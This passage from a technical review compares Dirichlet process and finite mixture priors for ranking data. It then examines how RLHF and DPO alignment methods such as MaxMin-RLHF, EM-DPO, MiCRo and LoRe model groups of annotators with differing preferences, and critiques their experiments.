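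The other remedy is a mixture of finite mixtures. This model gives the number of groups K its own prior, such as a geometric distribution, then draws the K groups' shares from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter does not shrink as K grows. Alamichel and colleagues credit Nobile (1994) with proving that the posterior for K concentrates on the true number of groups when the ranking model is right.

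Dirichlet process mixtures and mixtures of finite mixtures differ mostly in their priors on group sizes. Miller and Harrison show that under a Dirichlet process, given the number of groups K, the probability of the sizes a_1, …, a_K is proportional to 1/(a_1 × … × a_K). If 100 judges form two groups, the prior probability that one group has a single member is therefore 20%. In a mixture of finite mixtures with a uniform prior on the groups' shares, it is 2%.

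The Gnedin prior that Santi and colleagues use is of this kind. With two true groups and γ = 0.5, it gives a spurious third group a total weight of about 3/N (0.03 for 100 judges and 0.003 for 1,000), whereas under a Dirichlet process that weight would stay at ψ as N grows.

A mixture of finite mixtures is therefore the better choice for someone who believes the number of groups is fixed and wants to estimate it. Miller and Harrison attribute the problem to using the Dirichlet process for this purpose, not to the process itself. It assumes infinitely many groups, so if new niche tastes keep appearing as the sample grows, a growing count is correct. For Irish course choices, a growing number of groups seems at least as plausible as a fixed one.

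Alamichel and colleagues also discuss a procedure by Guha and colleagues (2021) that corrects the number of groups after an ordinary Dirichlet process run, and extend it to related priors. They prove that a finite mixture with more groups than necessary and a Dirichlet parameter of ψ/K has the same inconsistency, so assuming a large finite K does not solve the problem.

### When the model inside each group is wrong

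All the positive results assume that each group follows its ranking model exactly. If every judge puts A first and orders B and C at random, there is only one group, but a Mallows model with a single precision can't describe it. The same precision has to govern both A's position and the order of B and C. The best fit has consensus A, B, C and θ = 1.35.

Two very precise groups, with consensus rankings A, B, C and A, C, B, fit these judges' rankings perfectly. Their likelihood is about 1.64 times that of the best single group for each judge, or about 20,000 times for 20 judges. With enough judges, this gain outweighs any reasonable prior on the number of groups. A generalized Mallows model with a precision of zero at the second rank would fit the same rankings with only one group, and so would a Plackett–Luce model with a very large worth for A and equal worths for B and C.

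According to Alamichel and colleagues, Cai and colleagues (2021) proved more generally that, in mixtures of finite mixtures, the posterior number of groups grows without limit as the data accumulate if the model inside the groups is wrong. The evidence for each improvement in fit grows in proportion to the number of judges, so it eventually outweighs any fixed penalty for adding another group. For rankings, the growth may stop eventually, because one very precise group for each possible order can imitate any population. With ten items, that would take up to 3.6 million groups, so the limit doesn't help in practice.

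This problem affects BIC and infinite mixtures as well as mixtures of finite mixtures, and I think it is more serious than the one Miller and Harrison found. The spurious groups they describe are tiny and easy to recognize, but groups that compensate for a wrong model can be large, as in the example, and can persist throughout the run. They also become more convincing as the sample grows. Some of the four business groups of Caron and colleagues might be of this kind, for instance if applicants vary smoothly in how far from Dublin they are willing to live.

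Miller and Harrison expected misspecification to severely affect estimates of the number of groups. One response is a "coarsened" posterior, which allows for data that only roughly follow the model. Alamichel and colleagues attribute this approach to Miller and Dunson (2019). A simpler check is to fit a Mallows mixture and a Plackett–Luce mixture and see which groups appear in both.

### What to report

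The number of groups should come with the value of ψ and an account of what happens when ψ changes. For a fixed ψ, this is easier than it sounds, because ψ enters the probability of a grouping with K groups only through ψ^K and a factor common to all groupings. An analyst who has run the sampler with ψ can therefore estimate the result for another value ψ′ by reweighting the draws:

P(K groups | data, ψ′) is proportional to (ψ′/ψ)^K × P(K groups | data, ψ).

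Zuccato and colleagues used ψ = 0.007 for the film viewers. If the 2% of draws without two groups all had three, raising ψ to 0.07 would raise the probability of three groups from 2% to 17%, and ψ = 1, a common default, would raise it to about 74%. The 74% is rough because it relies heavily on a small number of draws, and a new run with ψ = 1 might well find four or more groups. Even so, the 98% probability of two groups clearly depends on ψ. The evidence for at least two groups is much firmer, because the prior probability of a single group was 96%.

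If the sampler estimates ψ, the prior on ψ needs the same treatment. It also helps to report how many groups exceed each of several sizes, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5% of judges, and to repeat the run from different starting points. Meilă and Chen's range of 23 to 27 large groups over four runs is more informative than any single total.

The co-clustering matrix is less sensitive to spurious small groups. If about 100 of the 53,757 applicants are alone in each draw, and they are a different 100 each time, the probability that two similar applicants share a group falls by only about 0.4 percentage points. In a real small group, the same people stay together from draw to draw. Ali and colleagues report that many of their groups persisted for hundreds of iterations, but they describe only the final draw. The matrix entries for the nine home economics applicants would show whether that group persisted.

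The matrix also shows where a boundary between groups is uncertain. In the analysis by Caron and colleagues, many applicants had a substantial probability of belonging to either of two arts groups, one for general degrees and one for degrees that require choosing a major in advance. A list of the 26 groups does not show this overlap. The full matrix is unwieldy for large samples (the Irish data have 1.4 billion pairs of applicants), but averages between groups are enough for most purposes.

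Held-out prediction separately tests whether the groups are useful. It should compare a single group, the chosen number and a few alternatives. Predicting the lists of new judges tests whether the mixture describes the population, while predicting missing answers from judges already in the sample tests whether it has grouped them helpfully. The MovieLens test was of the second kind, with one missing preference for each of 206 users. With that many predictions, a success rate near 68% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so detecting a modest benefit from extra groups would take more held-out answers per user or a careful user-by-user comparison of the models.

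## How language-model alignment fits groups of annotators

Developers of language models also collect comparisons, usually between two responses to the same prompt, from annotators who may disagree. The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits one Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons. Since 2024, several methods have instead fitted a mixture, with a separate reward model or language model for each group. The methods below all fix the number of groups, K, before training.

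### One reward model for everyone

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual reward model as a pretrained language model that outputs a single number, the reward, instead of the next word. As in the feature version of the Bradley–Terry mixture, the reward is a weighted sum of features. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of these features. Training makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula and treats every comparison the same way, regardless of who made it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, or policy, so that its responses earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

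A reward model that fits pooled comparisons well reproduces the average choice. Suppose 80% of annotators choose response A over B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% do so with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is 0.74, which is 0.16 away from the majority's and 0.64 from the minority's. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that the error in a group's reward is at least proportional to one minus the group's share, and to a measure of how far its preferences differ from everyone else's. The paper calls the consequence for the policy an impossibility result. That term seems a little too strong, since no single policy can be ideal for groups that want opposite things, and the paper's own method also produces a single policy.

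Their experiment shows the size of the problem. They trained one reward model on simulated annotators from two groups, mixed in different proportions, and measured how often it predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

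When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. Most of this loss in accuracy has already occurred at 2 to 1, when the minority is a third of the annotators.

But pooling can also favour a minority's first choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, ranks responses by their Borda count, the share of comparisons each would win against the others. Suppose 60% of annotators always rank three responses A, B, C and 40% always rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 70%, because everyone prefers it to C. Pooled training therefore puts B first, although most annotators like A best. Without C in the data, it would put A first.

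### MaxMin-RLHF: several rewards, one policy

The method of Chakraborty and colleagues first learns K reward models, by alternating two steps:

1. For each annotator, multiply together the probabilities of that annotator's choices under each reward model. Assign the annotator to the model with the largest product.
2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it.

This is a "hard" form of expectation-maximization, because it assigns each annotator entirely to one group at every iteration. The data must show which comparisons came from the same annotator. The second stage trains a single policy. At each iteration, it calculates each group's average reward for the policy's current responses and updates the policy to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average.

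The smaller of the two MaxMin-RLHF experiments used GPT-2 to write film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied 80% of the preferences, favouring the more positive review, and the other 20% favoured the shorter one. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A single review can easily satisfy both preferences.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the annotators by following a description of each group's preferences. Each of the three datasets had two groups of 30 annotators for training and 10 for testing. With K = 2, the algorithm had assigned every annotator to the correct group after four iterations. Having groups of equal size and a K that matched the number of groups made the task easier.

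Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the trained policies with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The second group in each dataset, which is the minority when the groups are unequal, preferred the trained policy this often:

| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| One reward, groups 1 to 1 | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
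| One reward, groups 10 to 1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

The first group did no worse under MaxMin-RLHF than under the 10-to-1 policy in any dataset. With 50 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, so the gain over the 1-to-1 policy could easily be chance. The gain over the 10-to-1 policy is more believable, since it is at least 10 points in all three datasets. But that comparison is uneven, because the paper describes the clustering only for groups of equal size and doesn't establish that the algorithm would find a minority of one annotator in eleven.

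*MPO* (2025), which proposes combining policies after training instead, argues that the method's balancing of competing rewards makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute. Chidambaram and colleagues object to the method's goal, because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards for the same prompt. Adding 5 to all of a group's rewards would change none of its predicted choices, but it could stop that group from being the worst off.

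Setting each group's lowest reward to zero removes this ambiguity, but leaves another problem. In their example, one person gives three responses rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and another gives them 0, 10 and 1. Maximizing the lowest reward across people selects the third response, whose lowest reward is 0.02, over the second, whose lowest is 0.01. Compared with the second response, the third gives the first person 0.01 more and the second person 9 less.

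### EM-DPO: a language model for each group

Chidambaram and colleagues avoid separate reward models by building on DPO. In DPO, the reward of a response is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the original model. If the constant is 1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, their rewards differ by log 4, which implies that annotators choose A over B 80% of the time. Training adjusts the policy to fit these implied probabilities to the annotators' comparisons.

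EM-DPO starts with K copies of the language model. The E-step calculates each annotator's group probabilities from all of that annotator's choices and the groups' current shares, as in a Plackett–Luce mixture. The M-step trains each copy by DPO, weighting every comparison by the probability that its annotator belongs to that copy's group.

The difference between EM-DPO and hard assignment matters most when annotators have answered few questions. Suppose group 1 has 20% of the annotators, and one annotator makes two choices that each have probability 0.6 under group 1 and 0.5 under group 2. MaxMin-RLHF ignores the group shares and puts the annotator in group 1. EM-DPO gives group 1 a probability of 0.26. After twenty such choices that probability is 0.91, so the two methods nearly agree.

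The first version of the paper, from May 2024, has no experiment with a language model. It used 200 simulated annotators, who each made ten comparisons between three abstract options. The annotators were split into three groups of 53.5%, 33.5% and 13%, each with a different favourite. EM-DPO with K = 3 recovered these shares exactly. The test was easy because annotators almost never chose against their group's favourite.

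### Sharing one policy between the groups

EM-DPO produces K policies, which is enough if the developer knows which group a user belongs to. When the group is unknown, Chidambaram and colleagues use a single policy, chosen to minimize the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it loses by getting the shared policy instead of its own. In the example with rewards of 0, 10 and 1, this rule selects the second response, where the largest regret is 0.01.

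In the three-option experiment, pooled DPO served only the largest group. The min-max rule gave the three groups nearly equal weight, so a group with 13% of the annotators got about a third of the policy. Neither this rule nor MaxMin-RLHF accounts for group size, so an error in the number of groups can change the policy substantially. A spurious group with its own apparent taste would have as much influence as a real one, although splitting a real group into two identical halves does no harm, because both halves have the same regret.

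Regret also depends on how consistently a group answers. Suppose one group chooses A over B with probability 0.9 and another chooses B over A with probability 0.7. In the Bradley–Terry model, the rewards for A and B differ by 2.20 in the first group and 0.85 in the second. Ignoring the penalty for changing the original model, the two groups' regrets are equal when the policy produces A 72% of the time. This split is reasonable if the first group cares more, but the model gives the same result if the second group answered carelessly or if the algorithm placed some annotators in it by mistake.

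### EM-DPO on opinion polls and personality traits

The version that Chidambaram and colleagues published in 2026 adds experiments with language models. One dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains the answers that people in different countries gave to polls. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 annotators from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%), with 32 questions each. An annotator's answer was a random draw from the country's poll results, and the simulation then marked one of the other options, chosen at random, as rejected. For each country, they report the accuracy of whichever policy served it best:

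| Training | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 73.5% |
| Pooled DPO | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 73.0% |
| DPO with known countries | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% | 74.0% |

EM-DPO and pooled DPO are almost equally accurate, even though EM-DPO can choose among several policies for each country and pooled DPO has only one. Knowing the true countries raises accuracy only one percentage point above pooled DPO's, so no clustering method could have shown much benefit here.

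EM-DPO produced larger differences in reward between chosen and rejected responses than even training with known countries did. The policies may have become more confident without becoming more accurate. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest instead that EM-DPO found further structure within the countries, but this is hard to accept because the simulation gave every annotator from the same country the same answer probabilities.

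The second dataset, MPI, contains 990 short phrases scored on five personality traits. The experimenters invented three personalities, the second of which was the exact opposite of the first. Each simulated annotator gave only one answer, so annotator identity could not help reveal the groups. The experimenters chose this design to test the argument that choices among three responses can reveal groups that single comparisons cannot.

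| Training | Personality 1 (30%) | Personality 2 (30%) | Personality 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, three responses | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two responses | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Pooled DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| DPO with known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but achieved less than a third of the gain possible from knowing the personalities. Pooled DPO did best on the third personality, probably because the two opposed personalities' preferences cancelled out, leaving the third as the only consistent signal.

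The shared-policy results for MPI cover four fitted groups, although the simulation had three personalities, so at least one group doesn't correspond to a separate personality. The min-max rule reduced the largest regret from 4.14 under pooled DPO to 3.44 in MPI, and from 3.18 to 1.73 in the poll data. These regrets are for the groups that EM-DPO found, so they don't measure how well the shared policy served the three personalities or the four countries.

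Chidambaram and colleagues treat K as a hyperparameter, a setting the analyst tunes. They acknowledge that real preferences probably vary continuously. They also acknowledge that the algorithm is sensitive to its starting point, and they start it from a K-means clustering to reduce this sensitivity.

### MiCRo groups contexts

In MiCRo, Shen and colleagues keep the mixture but drop the annotators. K reward models, called heads, share the features of one frozen language model, and each head applies its own weights to them. A small network called the router reads the prompt x and gives head k a weight f_k(x), so that

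P(A beats B | x) = f_1(x) × P(A beats B | head 1) + … + f_K(x) × P(A beats B | head K).

Training maximizes the likelihood by gradient descent, with an extra term that discourages the router from relying on a single head.

MiCRo groups contexts rather than people because its weights depend only on the prompt. Two annotators who disagree about the same prompt get identical weights. The model can learn that clarity matters for programming questions and originality for stories, but not that a particular annotator dislikes long answers.

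The groups to recover in the two main training sets are rating criteria. HelpSteer2 has five, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and RPR has nine. The data doesn't include the criterion behind each comparison, so the same two responses can appear twice with opposite winners.

The accuracy reported for each criterion is that of the best head, which averaged 92.1% on RPR and 81.1% on HelpSteer2. Heads trained with the same weights for every prompt did slightly worse, and letting the weights depend on the prompt improved on them by 5.5% on RPR and 1.1% on HelpSteer2. The gain may be smaller on HelpSteer2 because every response in it is rated on all five criteria, so the prompt is little help in predicting which criterion produced a comparison.

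The individual results suggest that RPR contains fewer distinct tastes than K. Ten heads fall into three kinds:

| Heads | Clarity | Factual accuracy | Storytelling | Linguistic creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six heads | 9–38% | 4–34% | 78–88% | 78–95% |
| Three heads | 91–100% | 96% | 21–35% | 13–28% |
| One head | 92% | 87% | 51% | 65% |

Six heads reward creative writing, three reward clear and accurate writing, and one is a compromise between the two. Of the five heads for HelpSteer2, three favour helpful, correct and coherent responses and two favour long, complex ones. In both cases, K is larger than the number of groups because several heads share similar preferences.

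Shen and colleagues varied the number of heads, K, and found that accuracy on RPR was lower with one or five heads than with more, and then levelled off. They conclude that too many heads do little harm, since surplus heads get low weights, and they suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated. The scoring makes a large K look somewhat safer than it is, because each extra head is another chance to do well on a criterion. Shen and colleagues also found that more heads made the second stage of their method harder to train.

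That second stage adds the information about people that the first stage lacks. The router also takes a description of what the user wants as input, such as clear, easy-to-follow instructions, and learns from 50 labelled comparisons per criterion. It gives more weight to heads that predicted those comparisons well. MiCRo then scored 82.2% on RPR, compared with 65.9% for a single reward model, and 78.3% on HelpSteer2, compared with 76.3%. The user states a preference in words, so the method doesn't have to infer it from earlier choices.

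Much of the gain on RPR comes from the way Shen and colleagues built the training set. The mixture made little difference when they trained on preference-700K, a large collection of comparisons from many public sources in which they had planted no conflicting criteria. With this training data, a single reward model scored 80.0% on RPR, MiCRo scored 81.1%, and a mixture with fixed weights scored 79.0%. A single reward model trained on RPR itself scored only 65.9%.

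### What a mixture can gain without knowing the group

Shen and colleagues also prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when groups differ. However, their theorem averages each group's choice probability over all pairs of responses before comparing the groups. If both responses come independently from the same language model, that average is 0.5 for every group, since each response is equally likely to come first. The extra error in the bound is then zero, even if the groups differ. Applying the argument to each pair separately avoids the problem.

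Even the corrected theorem doesn't imply that a mixture would remove the error. In the earlier example, two groups of equal size choose A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A single model predicts 0.5 and has an average log loss of 0.69 per comparison, whereas a model given each annotator's group would have a loss of 0.33. A mixture without this information also predicts 0.5, so its loss is 0.69 too. It can do better only if something indicates the group, such as the prompt or the annotator's other answers.

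One of MiCRo's baselines is a mixture with fixed weights, which Shen and colleagues describe as the approach of MaxMin-RLHF. On HelpSteer2, this baseline scored 76.0%, slightly below the single reward model. But MaxMin-RLHF pools all of each annotator's answers before assigning the annotator to a group, and the baseline does not, so the baseline's poor result is little evidence against MaxMin-RLHF.

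### Later mixtures

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes EM-style mixtures as prominent among recent extensions of DPO. One of them, *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025), trains K policies with variational expectation-maximization, which maximizes a lower bound on the likelihood. Its E-step assigns group probabilities to each comparison separately, not to each annotator. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, one choice of A gives the first group a probability of 0.9. Ten such choices by the same annotator would make the first group almost certain, but this method never combines them. Its convergence theorem guarantees that the gradient approaches zero, which is also true at a poor local optimum.

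MixDPO, a separate method by Imai and colleagues (2026), models variation across the population instead of fitting groups. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), it learns how sensitivity to differences in reward varies.

### Identity, planted groups and K

The experiments with the three main methods differ in whether they use annotator identity, but nearly all of them rely on groups that the experimenters created:

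| Method and data | Uses annotator identity? | Groups planted or found? | Number of groups fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF, Tulu2-7B | Yes | Planted: two simulated groups | 2 |
| EM-DPO, three options | Yes | Planted: three simulated groups | 3 |
| EM-DPO, GlobalOpinionQA | Yes | Planted: four countries | 4; K is a hyperparameter |
| EM-DPO, MPI | One answer per annotator | Planted: three personalities | 4; K is a hyperparameter |
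| MiCRo, HelpSteer2 and RPR | No | Planted: five and nine criteria | 5 and 10 in the detailed results; K varied |
| MiCRo, preference-700K | No | Not planted | Fixed K |

None of these experiments recovers groups of real annotators from choices linked to the people who made them. In the simulations with annotators, all members of a group have the same preferences, so the mixture's main assumption holds exactly. Members of a real group would differ more, and a fit might need extra groups to account for those differences.

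Such simulations leave out the connections between a person's answers. The people polled for GlobalOpinionQA presumably had consistent political or religious views, so their answers to one question would help predict their answers to others. But the simulation draws each of an annotator's 32 answers independently from the national percentages. Two simulated Mexican annotators therefore differ only by chance, and the data contain no groups within Mexico for the algorithm to find.

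## Why alignment fixed the number of groups, and what an infinite mixture would add

The mixtures in the previous section all fix the number of groups, K, and most of them use expectation-maximization (EM). EM with a fixed K dominates among methods that use groups, but these mixtures are only a small part of the field. Liu and colleagues describe a single reward model for everyone as still the usual practice. Many methods that do personalize rewards have no groups.

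Some developers also have a good reason to pool annotators' rankings. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that annotators may extend the designers' judgments to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. If they only extend the designers' judgments, disagreement between them is noise, and a model with groups would mostly fit their errors. Groups become useful when the annotators represent a population whose views differ.

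### Methods without groups

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes each annotator by a list of numbers, z, instead of a group. An encoder network takes several of the annotator's comparisons and outputs a normal distribution for z. The reward model takes a response and a value of z drawn from this distribution. Training raises the probability of the annotator's choices and penalizes moving the distribution of z away from a common prior.

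Poddar and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty, with simulated users who each cared about one criterion. With two users, a reward model based on GPT-2 predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a single Bradley–Terry model. With four users, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The gain with two users looks larger than it would on natural data, because they removed the comparisons on which all users agreed. That left only comparisons on which the two users disagreed, so a single model could do little better than chance.

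When Poddar and colleagues plotted z for the two users, the points formed two clusters. The encoder had separated the groups without anyone specifying K, which removes part of the motivation for an infinite mixture. Recent work such as *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) still uses continuous descriptions.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns B basic rewards that all annotators share. Each annotator has non-negative weights that add up to one, and their reward for a response is the weighted sum of the basic rewards. For a new annotator, the method only has to fit the weights, which may take just a few comparisons.

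A mixture is the special case of LoRe in which every annotator puts all the weight on one basic reward. Suppose one basic reward puts A above B by 2 and another puts B above A by 2. In LoRe, an annotator with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has a reward difference of 1 and chooses A 73% of the time. A two-group mixture that gives the annotator a 75% chance of belonging to the first group makes a similar prediction, 69%. But further answers move the mixture's prediction towards 88% or 12%, because each annotator in a mixture belongs wholly to one group. LoRe suits people whose tastes lie between two extremes, for whom a mixture would need extra groups.

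As Bose and colleagues describe it, PAL places each annotator at a weighted average of B prototype points and calculates rewards from distances to that point. In both LoRe and PAL, the analyst still has to choose B, which is another form of deciding how many distinct tastes exist.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, object to fixing a set of reward models in advance, because a new kind of annotator then requires retraining. Their transformer takes a new person's comparisons as part of its input and predicts the next choice without changing its parameters. It can also use how long each choice took. In their model of decisions, people take 0.25 units of time on average when two options have equal rewards and 0.12 when the rewards differ by 4, so a quick answer suggests a strong preference. The accuracy of its predictions was:

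| Model and data | Familiar people, choices only | Unfamiliar people, choices only | Familiar people, with times | Unfamiliar people, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, simulated | 93.6% | 78.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, simulated | 92.5% | 69.4% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-2, real choices between foods, 16 examples | 67.5% | 63.1% | 71.0% | 70.5% |

Response times help most with people unlike those in the training data. Sun and colleagues go further and claim that even expressive transformers can't adapt to a person from choices alone. Their proof covers only a single layer of simplified attention, which applies a fixed linear map to a summary of the answers. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover a person's weights from enough choices, so the limitation comes from the architecture.

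*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for how each annotator uses a rating scale. It models a rating as a slope times the shared model's reward, plus an offset, and pulls each annotator's estimates towards the population average. If slopes vary between annotators with variance 1 and one annotator's slope estimate has a sampling variance of 3, that estimate gets a weight of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 and the population average gets 0.75.

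On PRISM, a public dataset with a stable identifier for each annotator, this reduced the root-mean-square error of predicted ratings by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 on a 100-point scale. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%, because a positive slope and an offset cannot change which of two responses a person is predicted to prefer. The method therefore complements groups. Raj also tested whether six characteristics, including age, education and politics, explained the differences between annotators. Only gender was reliably related to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation, so sorting people by demographics would be a poor substitute for learning from their answers.

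A reward model can also represent disagreement without describing the annotators. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives each response a mean reward and a variance, which is high if the response divides people. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add labels that record which of two quality thresholds, one low and one high, each response exceeds. Their model can identify a divisive response but cannot predict who will like it.

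### An infinite mixture for the choices of a language model

One Bradley–Terry mixture with a Dirichlet process prior has now appeared, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted it mainly to the choices of seven language models. Each model repeatedly compared all pairs of 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The mixture draws a group afresh for each comparison, so a group represents a way in which one language model sometimes chooses, rather than a set of human judges.

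Chawla and colleagues report an effective number of groups,

exp(−(τ_1 log τ_1 + τ_2 log τ_2 + …)),

where the τ are the groups' shares. Two equal groups give 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4. The estimates ranged from 1.0 to 4.9. For human answers to the car dilemmas, the effective number was 2.6.

In the city task, where every question has a correct answer, one language model had 4.9 effective groups and another had 3.0. Disagreement about which city is larger is unlikely to come from competing values, so some groups probably compensate for a wrong statistical model within each group. The 4.9 estimate is also less reliable because it requires at least five groups, and in simulations the method recovered up to four groups well but did worse with five.

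The papers that fix K for human annotators do not appear to explain why they avoided a Dirichlet process. *MoPLEx* comes closest, since it calls adapting the number of groups during continual learning an open problem. Six explanations seem plausible. Authors state some of the underlying difficulties, but in every case it is an inference that these led to a fixed K.

### Few comparisons per annotator, or no identifiers

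Poddar and colleagues say their encoder needs several comparisons from the same annotator, but they expect these to be easy to get when annotators answer in batches. Bose and colleagues criticize earlier methods, including Poddar and colleagues' method, for needing a lot of data from each user. Neither point favours a fixed K, because finite and infinite mixtures depend equally on knowing which answers came from the same person.

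The amount of data varies widely:

| Data | Annotators | Comparisons per annotator |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, as Raj prepared it for a reward model | 1,391 people | about 19 |
| Food choices used by Sun and colleagues | 42 people | 60 to 200 |
| Persona subset used by *MoPLEx* | 12 profiles | about 159 for training |

Nineteen comparisons can be enough to tell which group an annotator belongs to. Suppose two groups of equal size are already well understood, and on every question members of one choose A with probability 0.7 and members of the other with probability 0.3. Nineteen answers then place an annotator in the right group 97% of the time, or 84% if the groups disagree on only six of the questions. A group of 30 PRISM annotators would supply about 580 comparisons for estimating the group's own weights, which is reasonable for 50 features but far too few for 4,096.

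Missing annotator identifiers are a more serious problem. In a toy example, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered the preferences of two annotators from anonymous comparisons by fitting a mixture of two models. But the experimenters knew that there were two annotators and used the right model of how each one chose. With real anonymous data, neither a finite nor an infinite mixture can recover which comparisons came from the same annotator.

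Response times might partly replace multiple answers from each person. In the decision model of Sun and colleagues, annotators who choose A with probability 0.9 or 0.1 take 0.18 units of time on average, while indifferent annotators take 0.25. Response times could therefore distinguish two opposed groups from a single indifferent one even if each person answered only once, provided everyone weighs decisions in the same way. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reliable times may be hard to collect.

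*MoPLEx* shows how little a single comparison reveals about an annotator's group. On the Persona data, with 12 groups, MaxMin-RLHF, EM-DPO and MiCRo put only 18% to 20% of test comparisons in the right group. Random labels would also score roughly 18%, because there were only 258 test comparisons and the scoring matched fitted groups to true ones in whichever way gave the highest score. The test apparently assigned each comparison to a group separately, so MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO could not benefit from pooling an annotator's answers.

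*MoPLEx* itself scored 57%, which is surprisingly high. A comparison has only two possible results, so with 12 equal groups, a method that sees only the result can identify the right group at most 2/12 = 17% of the time. The prompts or responses presumably also contained clues to the group. Its 71% on UltraFeedback is easier to believe, because each ranking covered four responses and there were only four groups.

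### Nearly every response is a new item

Bose and colleagues explain why estimating a worth for each item is hopeless in their setting. An item is a prompt together with a response, so a vocabulary of V tokens and texts of L tokens give V^L possible items. With V = 32,000 and L = 2,048, that is about 10^9,226 items, so annotators will rarely judge the same one.

The reply is to use the feature version of the Bradley–Terry mixture, which gives each group weights on features that all responses share. Bose and colleagues use the same idea in one version of LoRe. It keeps a pretrained reward model frozen and learns a matrix that turns the model's last-layer features into B basic rewards.

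New items may help explain why infinite mixtures from statistics have not spread to alignment. Most of those models are built for items that recur, such as films or degree courses, and would need rewriting before anyone could apply them to a preference dataset. But new items can't explain the preference for a fixed K, since a finite mixture with a separate worth for each item would fail on them too.

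### Every group needs a trained network

*MoPLEx* reports that training a mixture with K groups and m responses per prompt takes about K × m times the computation and memory of training one model on one response. With 12 groups, exact training ran out of memory on a 48 GB GPU when rankings had more than 20 responses, even though the language model had only 0.6 billion parameters. *MoPLEx* therefore calculates the rewards of a few responses exactly and uses gradients to approximate the others, which reduces the computation and memory by a factor of two or three.

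Sampling would probably make the problem much worse. A Gibbs sampler changes the members of each group at every iteration, so 20,000 iterations with 12 groups would require 240,000 rounds of retraining. This seems the most convincing reason to avoid an infinite mixture of complete language models.

It does not apply if the groups share a frozen network and differ only in a small set of weights. Poddar and colleagues already calculate the features of each prompt and response once and store them, and the heads in MiCRo share a frozen language model. With 50 features and PRISM's 26,876 comparisons, the main matrix calculation takes about 67 million multiplications per iteration, or 1.3 trillion for 20,000 iterations. An ordinary computer could probably finish the run within an hour.

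The choice of frozen features matters, though. If half the annotators prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, training a reward model on the pooled data does little to make it represent length well. Features from a general language model avoid this problem but usually number in the thousands. LoRe learns its basic rewards from data with annotator identifiers, so those rewards could serve as a compact set of features for an infinite mixture.

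### EM fits the way developers train models

This explanation is entirely an inference, but a plausible one. Refitting a group in EM is an ordinary training run with a weight on each comparison's loss. A team that already trains reward models can add the weights with a small change to its code, whereas a Gibbs sampler needs random draws that standard training software doesn't provide.

Gradient-based methods can also fit a Dirichlet process mixture. If we cut off the stick-breaking construction at a generous maximum, such as 30 groups, the model has a fixed number of parameters and most groups can stay nearly empty. Chawla and colleagues did this and sampled the parameters with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to propose large moves that it is likely to accept. They flagged poor convergence in 4 of their 29 fits, so the approach can work, but its convergence needs checking.

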